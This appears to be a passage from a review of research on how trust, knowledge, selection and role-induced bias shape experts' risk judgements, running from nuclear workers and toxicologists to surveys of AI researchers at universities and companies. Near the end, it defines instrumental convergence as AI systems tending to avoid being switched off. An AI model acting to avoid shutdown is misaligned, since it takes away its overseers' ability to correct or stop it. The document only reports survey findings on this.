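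Both explanations can be partly true. A person may start with a vague liking for nuclear power, therefore trust its managers, and then accept their assurances about a new waste site. Siegrist (2021) reviewed the literature in *Trust and Risk Perception* and concluded that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group studied. Most of the research consisted of surveys, which provide little evidence about causes, so Siegrist called for more experiments, including tests of whether trust results from existing attitudes.

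### Limits to what experts know

Lennart Sjöberg has been the main sceptic about trust as an explanation of perceived risk. In 2001 he put the typical correlation between the two at about 0.3, which leaves more than 90% of the variation unexplained, and called the relationship weak. He suggested that many people doubt how much *anyone* knows. They may believe that a regulator is honest and competent but still worry that a technology has effects that science hasn't discovered, and more trust in the regulator would not reassure them.

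Whether a correlation of 0.3 is weak depends on how it compares with those for other influences on perceived risk. Many are that size or smaller, partly because ratings on a five-point scale contain a lot of random error, which limits how strongly anything can correlate with them. Sjöberg's explanation is also useful because it separates confidence in the people who manage a hazard from confidence in the science they rely on. Many surveys measure only the first.

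For scientists, confidence in the science may matter more than trust. In the 1990 sample, respondents who agreed that people can interpret scientific evidence to fit any point of view saw somewhat more risk in nuclear waste, even after the researchers controlled for trust and many other beliefs. Similarly, a toxicologist could trust a chemical company to follow its safety procedures but doubt that animal tests can detect every danger.

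Sjöberg also found that experts judge most risks much as the public does, but rate the risks they manage as far smaller. This resembles the nanotechnology result, in which developers and regulators rated other technologies similarly but disagreed about nanomaterials. One possible reason is that experts trust colleagues and procedures they know well. However, experts who manage a hazard also have more control over it, know more about it and have more to lose if others consider it dangerous.

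### How trust is lost and gained

By the early 1990s, the public had little trust in the US Department of Energy, which was searching for a permanent nuclear waste site. In *Perceived risk, trust, and the politics of nuclear waste*, Slovic, Flynn and Layman (1991) traced opposition to the site partly to images of dread that people had associated with radioactivity since its discovery, and partly to the mishandling of waste at military weapons plants. They thought the resulting distrust would take a long time to overcome. They advised postponing the permanent repository and storing the waste in dry casks at the reactors while the government dealt with the social and political problems.

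In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), Slovic gave a general reason why such distrust lasts. He argued that conflicts over risk come less from public ignorance than from an open political system in which technological and social changes steadily destroy trust. He also presented evidence for the asymmetry principle, the idea that trust is easier to destroy than to create. In the case of nuclear energy, bad events reduced people's stated trust much more than good events increased it. News outlets report reactor accidents but usually not a decade without one.

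Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, found the same imbalance between bad and good news when they asked 396 people in Britain about events involving genetically modified food. But most of the British public already opposed the food, so bad news may have had more effect because it agreed with what people thought. When the researchers separated respondents by attitude, people with clear views on either side interpreted events in line with those views. Bad news still outweighed good only among people with intermediate attitudes.

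A made-up example shows how much the mix of attitudes can matter. Suppose a typical bad or good event changes trust by these amounts on a ten-point scale:

| Attitude | Bad event | Good event |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | −2.0 | +0.5 |
| Undecided | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Supporters | −0.5 | +2.0 |

In a population with 60% opponents, 20% undecided and 20% supporters, a bad event lowers average trust by 1.6 points and a good event raises it by 0.9. If 20% are opponents and 60% are supporters, a bad event lowers average trust by 1.0 point and a good event raises it by 1.5. The good event then has the larger effect, although every undecided person still gives more weight to bad news.

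Respondents to the 1990 survey also said they would more readily raise their estimate of nuclear waste risk than lower it. On a likelihood scale from 1 to 4, the difference was 0.54 points among Sierra Club members, 0.41 among the public and 0.16 among scientists. The researchers called this tendency the "risk ratchet".

Distrust of the source can't explain why bad news affected respondents more than good news, since they imagined the same neutral source for both. One scientist wrote on the questionnaire that he had deliberately answered this way because overestimating the risk would do less harm than underestimating it. The same reasoning can lead a scientist to take a more precautionary position on radiation standards. The scientists' smaller imbalance suggests that the difference between the effects of bad and good news may be smaller for them than for the public, but they were predicting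 their own reactions, which people often get wrong.

### From the public to employees

The best direct evidence on employees comes from questionnaires completed by 428 workers at a nuclear plant, which Kivimäki, Kalimo and Salminen (1995) analysed in *Perceived Nuclear Risk, Organizational Commitment, and Appraisals of Management*. Those who trusted top management more and were more satisfied with it thought nuclear power safer and were more willing to accept the organisation's goals and values. Kivimäki and Kalimo had already reported in *Risk perception among nuclear power plant personnel* that workers who considered a serious accident more likely were less committed to the organisation. Both papers describe 428 employees, so they probably draw on the same workforce and shouldn't count as two independent results.

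The American laboratory survey of 1993–94 also found that staff with more trust in the Departments of Defense and Energy and in laboratory scientists saw less risk in managing nuclear weapons. Trust and perceived risk are therefore correlated among employees as well as the public, but the cause may differ. If managers ignore an employee's safety complaint, the employee has good reason both to trust them less and to expect more accidents. Members of the public rarely see how managers treat such complaints.

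A correlation within a workforce also doesn't establish a difference between employers. For that, staff would have to trust the organisation more than comparable scientists elsewhere do. This is plausible, since people can avoid or leave an employer they distrust, but none of these studies measured it.

By a rough estimate, trust alone could produce a detectable difference in perceived risk between scientists with different employers. If scientists at nuclear plants gave their industry a trust score of 7, compared with the 3.8 that scientists gave it in 1990, their perceived risk would be about 0.3 points lower on the five-point scale, using the public's coefficient of 0.09. Using the smaller coefficient for scientists from the larger model, it would be about 0.2 points lower. A difference of 0.11 between two equal halves of the 1990 sample would have been statistically significant. The score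 of 7 is a guess, and both coefficients come from people who mostly did not work at nuclear plants.

This estimate could hold even if trust isn't the cause. If a favourable attitude to nuclear power leads people to join the industry, trust it and consider it safe, a survey would still find that its staff saw less risk. The cause would affect how staff respond to a scandal that destroys their trust in management. If trust lowers perceived risk, they should become more worried. If trust and perceived risk both come from a general attitude to nuclear power, their worry might change little unless the scandal also changed that attitude.

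Knowledge complicates the prediction because employees usually know more about the hazard than outsiders do. Siegrist and Cvetkovich's account implies that employees should rely less on trust, so the difference of 0.2 or 0.3 points would shrink, perhaps to nothing. Their estimates would then depend on what they had learned at work, which could be reassuring (the safeguards are better than outsiders think) or alarming (the backup pump often fails). Newer evidence from Pauer and colleagues suggests that feeling well informed does not make trust less important, in which case the difference should remain. Neither study tested specialists, so applying either to a reactor engineer is an inference.

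It is also uncertain whether knowledge makes people less worried. The 1990 respondents answered three questions about radiation, such as whether the body can repair tissue damaged by it. Scientists got 2.27 right on average and the public 0.87. Among scientists, each correct answer was associated with a perceived waste risk 0.30 points lower, before the researchers controlled for other beliefs. If all the staff at a nuclear organisation answered every question correctly, their knowledge would predict a risk rating about 0.2 points lower than the average scientist's, similar to the estimate for trust.

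But the correct answer to all three questions was the reassuring one, so a person who liked nuclear power and guessed would have scored well. Random guessing between "agree" and "disagree" would have given an average of 1.5, far above the public's score. The questions therefore seem to have measured people's fear of radiation as well as their knowledge of it. In the 2024 replication, people who felt better informed about the 33 risks saw slightly more risk in them, with a correlation of 0.20. Studies of employees provide better evidence. The Swedish plant workers who knew less about radiation saw more risk, as did American laboratory staff who rated their own knowledge lower. Both results could still reflect differences in jobs or attitudes.

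Research on gaining and losing trust suggests that a failure would most affect employees with no firm view of the technology, perhaps new recruits or administrative staff. No study of employees has tested this prediction. If Slovic's asymmetry applied to everyone, employees might trust their organisation less than outsiders do, because they hear about near misses that never reach the newspapers. But a workforce probably contains many supporters of the technology, and Poortinga and Pidgeon's results suggest that supporters interpret events favourably.

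If trust in an employer lowers perceived risk, it should do so only for hazards that the employer manages, which researchers can check with ordinary surveys. The laboratory staff of 1993–94 fit this pattern well, since they saw little risk in the handling of American weapons but rated foreign nuclear threats higher than the Union of Concerned Scientists members did. Among the British toxicologists, however, those in industry also saw less risk than academics in alcohol and suntanning, which no chemical company controls, so something broader than trust in the employer must have contributed to that gap.

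The same reasoning applies to different organisations in one industry. An engineer may trust her own plant and doubt a competitor's, so she could report as much worry as a university scientist when asked about nuclear power in general, but less when asked about her own plant. Most of the surveys of scientists were about the technology in general, so they may have missed differences that trust in a particular employer would produce.

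## Whether the job changes the judgement

An engineer who trusts the reactor company she works for may have joined it because she already trusted the nuclear industry, or she may have come to trust it after a few years there. A survey taken at one date gives the same result either way. But the possible causes of a difference between employers produce different patterns of opinion over a career. The table shows the pattern expected from each cause at an employer whose staff see less risk than similar scientists elsewhere.

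| Cause | New recruits | Long-serving staff | People who have left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | See less risk before they start | Like recruits, or lower if worried colleagues have left | More worried than those who stayed, if they left over risk |
| Better knowledge | Like outsiders with the same training | Lower if what they learned was reassuring | Keep their view, because they keep the knowledge |
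| Motivated reasoning | Lower soon after they accept the job | Lower for hazards that affect the employer's interests | Move back towards outsiders once the interest ends |
| Socialisation | Like outsiders | Lower the longer they stay | Drift towards the views of new colleagues |

All four causes can produce low ratings among long-serving staff, who make up most of the respondents in a typical workforce survey. Recruits and leavers are more informative. Barke and colleagues compared nuclear laboratory staff with members of the Union of Concerned Scientists. They expected a mixture of causes: scientists choose organisations whose positions suit them, and are then influenced by their peers and perhaps by the organisation's interests.

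### Selection

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed that organisations grow more uniform through attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to organisations that seem to suit them, organisations hire those who seem to fit, and people who turn out not to fit tend to leave. Schneider used "selection" only for hiring, but all three steps are selection in the broader sense, because none requires anyone to change their mind.

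Attrition can be mistaken for a change of mind. Suppose a company hires 100 scientists, half of whom rate a hazard at 6 out of 10 and half at 4, for an average of 5. Over ten years, 30 of those who rated it 6 leave, but only 10 of those who rated it 4 do. The 60 who remain average 4.7. A survey would show that veterans saw less risk than new recruits, and a reader might conclude that the company had reassured them, although nobody's rating had changed.

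Perko and colleagues found that new nuclear employees already saw more risk in X-rays than in a nuclear accident, which is consistent with selection. But these employees had already started their jobs, and experiments suggest that a role can affect someone's judgement within an hour. To separate selection from the effect of the job, researchers have to question people before they accept an offer.

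Scientists may work with an industry for reasons that have little to do with their views of its hazards. McCambridge and Mitchell (2022), in *The Views of Researchers on the Alcohol Industry's Involvement in Science*, interviewed 37 experienced alcohol researchers in ten countries, 23 of whom had direct experience of relationships with the industry. Many thought that scarce public funding gave the industry its opportunity to become involved, and one had considered industry money as a hedge against failing to win public grants. If the need for funding decides who works with an industry, those scientists should start out about as worried about its hazards as their colleagues, and selection can explain little of any later difference in their views.

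Other answers suggest that attitudes also matter. One participant felt pressure to avoid all contact with the industry and became more determined to have it. Another asked why anyone early in their career would take the risk when colleagues had become so hostile. If scientists lose their peers' respect for working with an industry, those who still do it are probably the ones who find the objections least convincing. Selection could therefore grow stronger as an industry becomes more controversial. However, the interviews were about funding and collaboration, and taking a job is a bigger commitment than taking a grant.

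### Knowledge

In the American surveys, better-informed scientists tended to report less nuclear risk. But the gap between laboratory staff and Union members was wider among those who rated their own knowledge highly. If knowledge explained the difference between employers, the gap should have been narrower in that group.

A self-rating is a crude measure of knowledge, so adjusting for it may remove only part of a difference that knowledge causes. Suppose company scientists rate a hazard 1 point lower than university scientists, entirely because they know more about it. A researcher gives everyone a quiz and adjusts for the scores. If half the variation in scores among people with the same employer is random error, the adjustment will remove only about half of the gap, and the rest will look like an effect of the employer. A difference that remains after adjusting for knowledge is therefore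 weak evidence against knowledge as the cause, unless the study measured knowledge well.

Experts can also be equally knowledgeable but know different things. A plant engineer reads maintenance reports, and a university epidemiologist reads cancer studies. Each might expect the other to change their mind after reading the documents they rely on. An obvious test is to give everyone the same information.

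### Experiments that assign roles

Researchers can't assign jobs at random, but they can randomly assign roles in an experiment and give every participant the same information. Any systematic difference in judgement then comes from the role rather than from selection or differences in knowledge.

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer. Paired participants took opposing sides in a motorcyclist's $100,000 lawsuit over a collision with a car. Autor (2006) describes the procedure in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Both participants read the same 27 pages of testimony and guessed how much a real judge had awarded. A guess within $5,000 of the actual award, $30,560, earned a $1 bonus. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and lost money to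 legal fees until they did.

Some pairs learned their roles before they read the testimony and others afterwards. Everyone had the same facts and the same stake in the negotiation, but only the pairs who already knew their roles could read the testimony with one side in mind, and they failed to settle more often. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) concluded from this and related experiments that the bias arises because people evaluate information selectively. By analogy, a toxicologist who first reads about a chemical as an employee of its manufacturer should be more susceptible to this bias than one who studied it for years before joining the company.

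Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, used the same lawsuit with 98 business students and rewarded accurate guesses with money or marks. On average, plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants, a gap more than two-thirds the size of the award. Other pairs first had to list the weaknesses of their own case. Their guesses differed by only $4,676, and 4% of them failed to settle, compared with 35% of the pairs who made no list. Only 23 pairs made lists, so the 95% confidence interval for their gap runs from about −$7,000 to $17,000, and a fair amount of bias may have remained. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had not helped. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

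The 1995 result may overstate the effect. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles from the start again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the replication favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They still considered the replication a success, and found that the way participants weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect on settlement, which supports the original explanation.

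A larger study found a strong effect on judgement itself. Spamann's *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (2020) analysed the predictions of 391 law students who had argued or judged a mock Supreme Court case on insider trading. Over 50% of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with under 20% of those who had argued for the defendant. The odds ratio was above 4, whereas the ratio between laboratory staff and Union members on the threshold model of radiation was about 2.6, or 3.1 excluding the undecided. Most students had spent 40 minutes or less on the case. Reminding some of them to answer as neutral observers made no detectable difference.

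The students had finished arguing and had nothing to gain from predicting a win for their own side. Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning" because the bias outlasts any motive for it. In *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014), participants who investigated a university cheating case on behalf of one side favoured that side, despite instructions to be fair and objective. If scientists behave the same way, those who leave a company may continue to see less risk even when they no longer have an interest in doing so. Researchers who survey them could then mistake a lasting bias for knowledge.

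### Auditors and payment for accuracy

Professionals are susceptible too. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 working auditors five accounting cases that the rules did not clearly settle. Half the auditors imagined that the company under audit had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. This gap is about 0.37 standard deviations, slightly smaller than the 0.46 between developers and regulators of nanomaterials.

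Eight percentage points is a modest effect, but the auditors had only an imaginary client. They had also recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a criminal conviction, and the consent form mentioned "auditor independence and bias", so they were probably on their guard against bias. Neither their age nor their years in auditing affected how often they approved the accounts.

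To test whether people believe their own biased judgements, Moore and colleagues ran a further experiment with 112 paid volunteers. Half acted as agents, advising either the buyer or the seller of a company. After reporting publicly to both sides, each agent gave the experimenter a private valuation. Agents earned a $3 bonus if this valuation was within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

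The agents therefore seem to have believed what they said. Those who worked for buyers thought their role had lowered their private valuation by an average of $0.13 million, but that valuation was $4.2 million below the experts' figure. Payment for accuracy did not remove the bias. It may have reduced it, but the experiment had no group without the bonus for comparison. The $3 bonus was small, though a larger one would not help people who can't tell that they are biased.

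How clients paid their agents did not significantly affect the private valuations. Some agents received a flat $9, others a share of the client's gains, and others the chance of future business. The experiment had only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay, so it could easily have missed an important effect. But even agents on a flat fee favoured their client, so agents can do this without a financial stake in the outcome.

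In a similar experiment in which every agent received a flat fee, the gap between sellers' and buyers' agents was $5.2 million. Agents who never met their clients leaned towards them by $1.4 million and the rest by $3.5 million, although chance could explain the difference. If contact with a client matters, a scientist who works beside a company's engineers every day may lean towards the company more than one who only receives a grant from it.

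It is unclear how well this applies to risk perception. Lawsuits and company sales require people to take sides, whereas a company may employ a toxicologist to find problems. Someone hired to look for danger could become biased towards finding it, which might help explain why hazard scientists saw more risk in nanomaterials than developers did.

### Socialisation

Decades in an organisation could strengthen the bias that a newly assigned role creates, or experience could correct it. In an earlier study that Spamann describes, law students still favoured their own side after spending a median of more than 30 hours on a practice case over several weeks. In his own data, the gap between the two sides was wider among students who learned their role about half an hour before the argument than among those who had known it for five days. The five-day group took the course in a different semester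 and read more about the case, so timing may not explain the difference, but the comparison gives no sign that the bias grows with time.

Organisations can also change what their staff regard as normal. *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest* (Moore and Loewenstein, 2004) argues that self-interest influences people automatically, while professional duty takes deliberate thought. Lapses begin with small decisions where the rules are unclear. Each lapse makes the next more comfortable, and stopping would mean admitting that the earlier ones were wrong. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

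Arthur Andersen is Moore and Loewenstein's main example. The firm's founder once told a client that was inflating its profits that he would not approve the accounts, even for all the money in Chicago. Over the years, the group that enforced professional standards lost influence to the salesmen, and the firm told new recruits that it was a business partner to its clients. A reactor engineer could similarly learn to treat small departures from a safety rule as normal. The account is plausible, but people usually tell such histories after a scandal, and firms that kept their standards attract less attention.

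To observe socialisation directly, researchers would have to measure the same person's views before and after they took the job. The surveys of nuclear workers, toxicologists and laboratory staff questioned people only once, so they can't show whether anyone changed. McCambridge and Mitchell came a little closer by asking alcohol researchers about their careers. Those who had worked with the industry said they had grown more sceptical of it, mostly because of bad experiences, which is the opposite of what socialisation into the industry's outlook would produce. All but four of the 37 participants would steer young researchers away from working with the industry.

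But people often misremember what they used to think, and the researchers might have grown sceptical anyway, because opinion across the whole field had turned against industry funding. They were also describing the industry's conduct, not the dangers of alcohol. A scientist can come to distrust a company's managers and still accept its view of a product, although the correlation between trust and perceived risk suggests that the two often change together.

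### Whether employees are right

An employer can make someone's judgement more accurate. If company scientists see less risk than university scientists, the university scientists may be the ones who are mistaken.

*Assessing the Reliability and Credibility of Industry Science and Scientists* (Barrow and Conrad, 2005) defends industry scientists. Barrow worked for Dow Chemical and Conrad for the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association. They point out that companies pay for most safety testing of chemicals and that company scientists are experts on the substances their employers make. Excluding these scientists from government advisory panels could therefore remove the people who know a particular chemical best.

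Barrow and Conrad distinguish conflict of interest from bias. A conflict of interest is a concrete financial stake in the subject under review, and they accept that it should usually disqualify someone from a panel. Bias is a point of view that comes from a person's field, experience or association with a group. They quote an Environmental Protection Agency advisory committee, which considered this kind of bias probably unavoidable in any scientist. They recommend disclosing biases and balancing the panel.

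On this view, scientists outside industry need the same scrutiny. Barrow and Conrad give the example of a campaigner who serves on a panel while acting as an expert witness in a lawsuit on the same subject. They also mention a $210,000 grant to an environmental group for a campaign that included removing industry-funded scientists from government advisory boards. University scientists have interests too, since a researcher who studies a hazard may win grants more easily if people think the hazard is serious. Some of the alcohol researchers thought any funder could bias research about equally, while others were especially worried about industry.

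The experiments with assigned roles support part of Barrow and Conrad's argument. If a flat fee and a client are enough to bias someone's judgement, a campaigner or a professor can be biased without any financial stake. But the finding is also a reason to take industry scientists' bias more seriously, because that bias may be as large as the effect of a conflict of interest. Disclosure can warn the rest of a panel, but those who disclose a bias may remain just as biased.

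Balancing the two sides worked surprisingly well in the company valuations. The midpoint between the two groups of agents was $13.7 million in one experiment and $13.9 million in the other, very close to the experts' $14 million. But the researchers had assigned equal numbers of people to opposite sides of a question with a roughly known answer. The company and university scientists on a panel could all be wrong in the same direction, which would make their average wrong as well.

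### A study that could separate the causes

A decisive study would ask the same people the same questions before, during and after employment. It would begin with doctoral students who have not yet applied for jobs, then follow those who join companies that build the technology and compare them with similar people who take jobs elsewhere. The best comparison group would be applicants the same companies narrowly rejected, since they wanted the same jobs. A stronger design would use an internship programme that chose among qualified applicants by lottery.

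The effect of employment is then the change among those who joined, minus the change in the comparison group:

effect = (joiners later − joiners before) − (others later − others before)

Suppose the joiners' average rating of a hazard falls from 4.2 to 3.6 out of 10, while the comparison group's falls from 4.8 to 4.6. The later gap is 1.0 point. Selection accounts for 0.6, because that gap existed before anyone started work, and employment accounts for 0.4. This calculation assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, for instance in response to new research or an accident in the news. The joiners' later average must also include those who have left the job, because their absence could change the average even if nobody's rating changed.

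Further tests could divide the remaining 0.4 points among knowledge, selective evaluation of evidence and socialisation. To test knowledge, researchers could show a random half of the comparison group the technical evidence that employees see. If that half's ratings fell to the employees' level, knowledge would be the likely cause. To test for selective evaluation, researchers could ask a random half of each group to list reasons why the technology might be more dangerous than they think. Listing dangers might worry anyone, so researchers would need to check whether it raised employees' ratings more than the comparison group's. If a company assigned recruits to teams at random, researchers could test for socialisation by checking whether recruits moved towards the views their team held before they arrived.

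The questions should cover the employer's technology, a competitor's version of it and some unrelated hazards, to show whether people changed their general outlook on risk or only their view of the employer's technology. The answers should be confidential, and each person should give both a rating and a probability that a specified event will happen by a specified date.

Such a study would need about 310 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 points, assuming ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points and a correlation of 0.6 between rounds. Few companies hire that many scientists at once, so several would have to take part, and the researchers would need to start with many more students than they expected to keep.

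People who leave their jobs would be the hardest to follow, and those who explain their departure in public, as some former staff of AI laboratories have done, may not be typical. Researchers should collect personal contact details at the start instead of relying on company mailing lists. They should also question leavers more than once, because a risk rating that stays low for years would suggest lasting knowledge or a lasting bias, while one that rises soon after the pay stops would suggest motivated reasoning.

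## AI researchers in universities and companies

Several surveys cover hundreds or thousands of people who work on AI, but few compare those at universities with those at companies. In the best comparison, from 2024, American AI experts at companies were less likely than those at universities to expect AI to harm the country, and much less likely to distrust companies that use it. In the largest survey, researchers in industry and academia were about equally likely to name human extinction as their main worry, but the survey could have missed a sizeable difference. Both results are weak evidence about frontier AI laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models, because most AI jobs in industry are elsewhere.

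### Surveys before 2024

AI Impacts, a research group interested in extinction risk, surveyed AI researchers several times between 2016 and 2023. The last survey had 2,778 respondents, whom the group found through papers at major conferences and in journals. Respondents estimated the probabilities of various outcomes, including human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40% gave catastrophic outcomes a chance above 10%.

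That figure covers everyone who answered, so it is compatible with a large difference by employer in either direction. If three-quarters of the respondents worked at universities, for example, the 40% could be an average of 45% at universities and 25% elsewhere, or of 35% at universities and 55% elsewhere.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking researchers for such probabilities treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are. This is a good reason not to use the answers as forecasts, but they can still show how worried someone is, which is enough to compare researchers at different employers.

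*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Horowitz and Dafoe, 2021) reports an earlier survey of 524 researchers who had published at leading conferences. They had moderate trust in most Western technology companies to shape AI in the public interest, but low trust in Facebook and in Chinese technology companies. They trusted scientific and international organisations most. A question about "companies" in general therefore combines firms that researchers trust to quite different degrees.

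### Distrust of companies and expected harm

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compared AI experts by type of employer in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). The centre listed the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, emailed 7,933 of them and received 1,013 usable replies between August and October 2024. About 670 respondents worked at universities or colleges and about 210 at private companies. The table gives odds ratios for company experts relative to university experts.

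| Answer | University | Company | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 39% | 0.43 |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 56% | 48% | 0.73 |
| AI's effect on the US over 20 years will be negative | 17% | 10% | 0.54 |
| AI's effect on the US over 20 years will be positive | 55% | 63% | 1.39 |
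| AI is more likely to harm than benefit me | 16% | 11% | 0.65 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 12% | 0.77 |

On every question, company experts were more favourable than university experts to AI or to the institutions around it. The two groups differed most in their views of companies. Company experts had only slightly more confidence in government, so they were not simply more trusting in general.

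Distrusting companies is different from thinking AI is dangerous. A professor may expect firms to misuse personal data and still think it absurd that AI could kill millions of people. A company engineer may trust her colleagues but think the technology extremely dangerous, which could be why she wants careful people to build it. The question covered companies that use AI as well as those that develop it, so some respondents may have been thinking of banks or employers.

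The question about AI's effect on the country comes closer to measuring perceived risk, but it combines benefits and harms. Someone who expects a 10% chance of disaster and a 90% chance of great prosperity could reasonably answer "positive". The most relevant question was how likely AI is to cause major harm to humans in the next 20 years. A fifth of all the experts thought this extremely or very likely, but McClain and colleagues did not break that answer down by employer.

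In percentage points, the gap in distrust (21) is three times as large as the gap in expecting a negative effect (7). The odds ratios are much closer, at 0.43 for distrust (95% confidence interval roughly 0.31 to 0.58) and 0.54 for expecting a negative effect (roughly 0.33 to 0.89). This is because few people in either group expected a negative effect, so a difference of a few points is relatively large. The survey is therefore weak evidence that working at a company matters more for trust than for expected harm.

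The two gaps may be connected. Sjöberg thought that trust and perceived risk typically have a correlation of about 0.3. If that is true here, the gap in trust would lead us to expect about 13% of company experts to foresee a negative effect, compared with 17% at universities. The actual figure for company experts was 10%, so differences in trust could account for about half of the gap in perceived risk, if trust influences perceived risk at all.

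The odds ratio of 0.54 for expected harm is within the range found between industry and university toxicologists, 0.29 to 0.65. But the Pew figures are unadjusted, and sex may be a confounder, since 63% of the men and only 36% of the women expected AI's effect on the country to be positive. If the university group had 10 percentage points more women than the company group, sex alone would produce a gap of 2.7 points, about a third of the 8-point gap between universities and companies.

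Field of research is a more serious problem. The conferences included a leading machine learning meeting and specialist meetings on fairness and ethics, but also a finance summit, a healthcare summit and several trade shows. If the university experts were more likely to study how algorithms discriminate, and the company experts more likely to build products, the two groups would disagree even if their employers had no influence on them. The response rate was 12%, and the groups may also have differed in their willingness to answer.

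### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, ran a larger survey in June and July 2024. They found authors through a website where researchers post new papers, invited 99,516 of them and analysed 4,260 responses. About 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and 23% worked in industry or government. Fewer than 8% of those invited completed the survey, which was available only in English.

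O'Donovan and colleagues gave respondents lists of possible risks and benefits to choose from, and also asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They assigned each of the 3,718 answers by hand to up to three of 51 categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparably irreversible catastrophe, came to 3.4%, and a separate category for worries about whether people can control AI and align it with human values came to 4.0%.

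Karanam reported in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that similar shares of researchers in academia and industry named existential risk. The published paper does not give the two percentages. Karanam did most of the coding.

This result doesn't conflict with the AI Impacts figure of 40%. A researcher who puts the chance of human extinction at 15% may still name misinformation as their main worry, because it is already happening or because they work on it. A person's main worry depends on how their worries compare with each other, so two groups could name existential risk equally often and still give it very different probabilities.

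Researchers in firms were more likely than those in universities to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. Lynn's industry scientists had also tended to think that people exaggerated the risks of advanced technology. Researchers in firms named hype more often (7% against 4%) and jobs slightly more often (9% against 7%). Almost none of them named environmental damage, compared with 2% at universities. O'Donovan and colleagues give the same p-value, 0.00002, for the results on hype and the environment and for an unrelated result on privacy, so at least one of these may be a misprint.

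The two groups gave similar answers to a question that affects companies' profits: 47% of academic researchers and 43% of industry researchers thought that AI companies should need creators' explicit permission to train models on their text or images. If motivated reasoning had shaped the answers, the gap should have been wider. However, many of the industry researchers may have worked for firms that use AI models without training any.

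Researchers' expectations about AI's future predicted worry about existential risk or alignment better than their employer did. About half of the respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. The survey did not define AGI, but the term usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Around 5% of researchers who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not.

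### How large a difference the survey could have missed

Although the survey was large, only about 126 people (3.4%) named existential risk. If they were spread evenly across types of employer, about 29 of them worked outside universities and research organisations, and the comparison depends on those 29.

Suppose the 3,718 people who answered the question were divided between employers in the same way as the whole sample, with 2,863 at universities or research organisations and 855 elsewhere. If both groups named existential risk equally often, the standard error of the difference between them would be

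√(0.034 × 0.966 × (1/2,863 + 1/855)) = 0.0071

or 0.71 percentage points. An observed difference is statistically significant at the usual level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, which is 1.4 points here. (With answers from all 4,260 respondents, it would have been 1.3 points.) But a true difference of 1.4 points would reach significance only about half the time, because chance makes the observed difference smaller than the true one about as often as it makes it larger. For an 80% chance of detection, the true difference would have to be about 2 points.

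A difference of two percentage points is large relative to an average of 3.4%. It could mean that 3.9% of university researchers and 1.9% of the others named existential risk, an odds ratio of about 0.5.

For each country, the table gives the approximate chance that the survey would have detected a difference as large as the one between that country's industry and university toxicologists.

| Difference as large as among | Odds ratio | Universities | Elsewhere | Chance of detection |
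|---|---|---|---|---|
| American toxicologists | 0.29 | 4.1% | 1.2% | Over 99% |
| Canadian toxicologists | 0.52 | 3.8% | 2.0% | About 80% |
| British toxicologists | 0.65 | 3.7% | 2.4% | About 40% |

The survey is therefore good evidence against a very large difference by employer in how often researchers name existential risk, but poor evidence against a moderate one. The calculation also slightly overstates the survey's ability to detect a difference, because the 855 people include government employees. If 600 of them worked in industry, the difference between industry and universities would have to be about 2.3 points for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

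### Familiarity with safety research

Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their familiarity with AI safety research helped predict their concern. Field asked how well they knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23.

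Field suggests that some experts are sceptical about AI risk because they don't know the arguments. In the nuclear surveys, by contrast, better-informed scientists usually saw less risk. The difference may lie in what the researchers counted as knowledge. The answers to the 1990 radiation quiz were all reassuring, while AI safety research consists largely of reasons to worry. People already worried about AI also have more reason to read that research.

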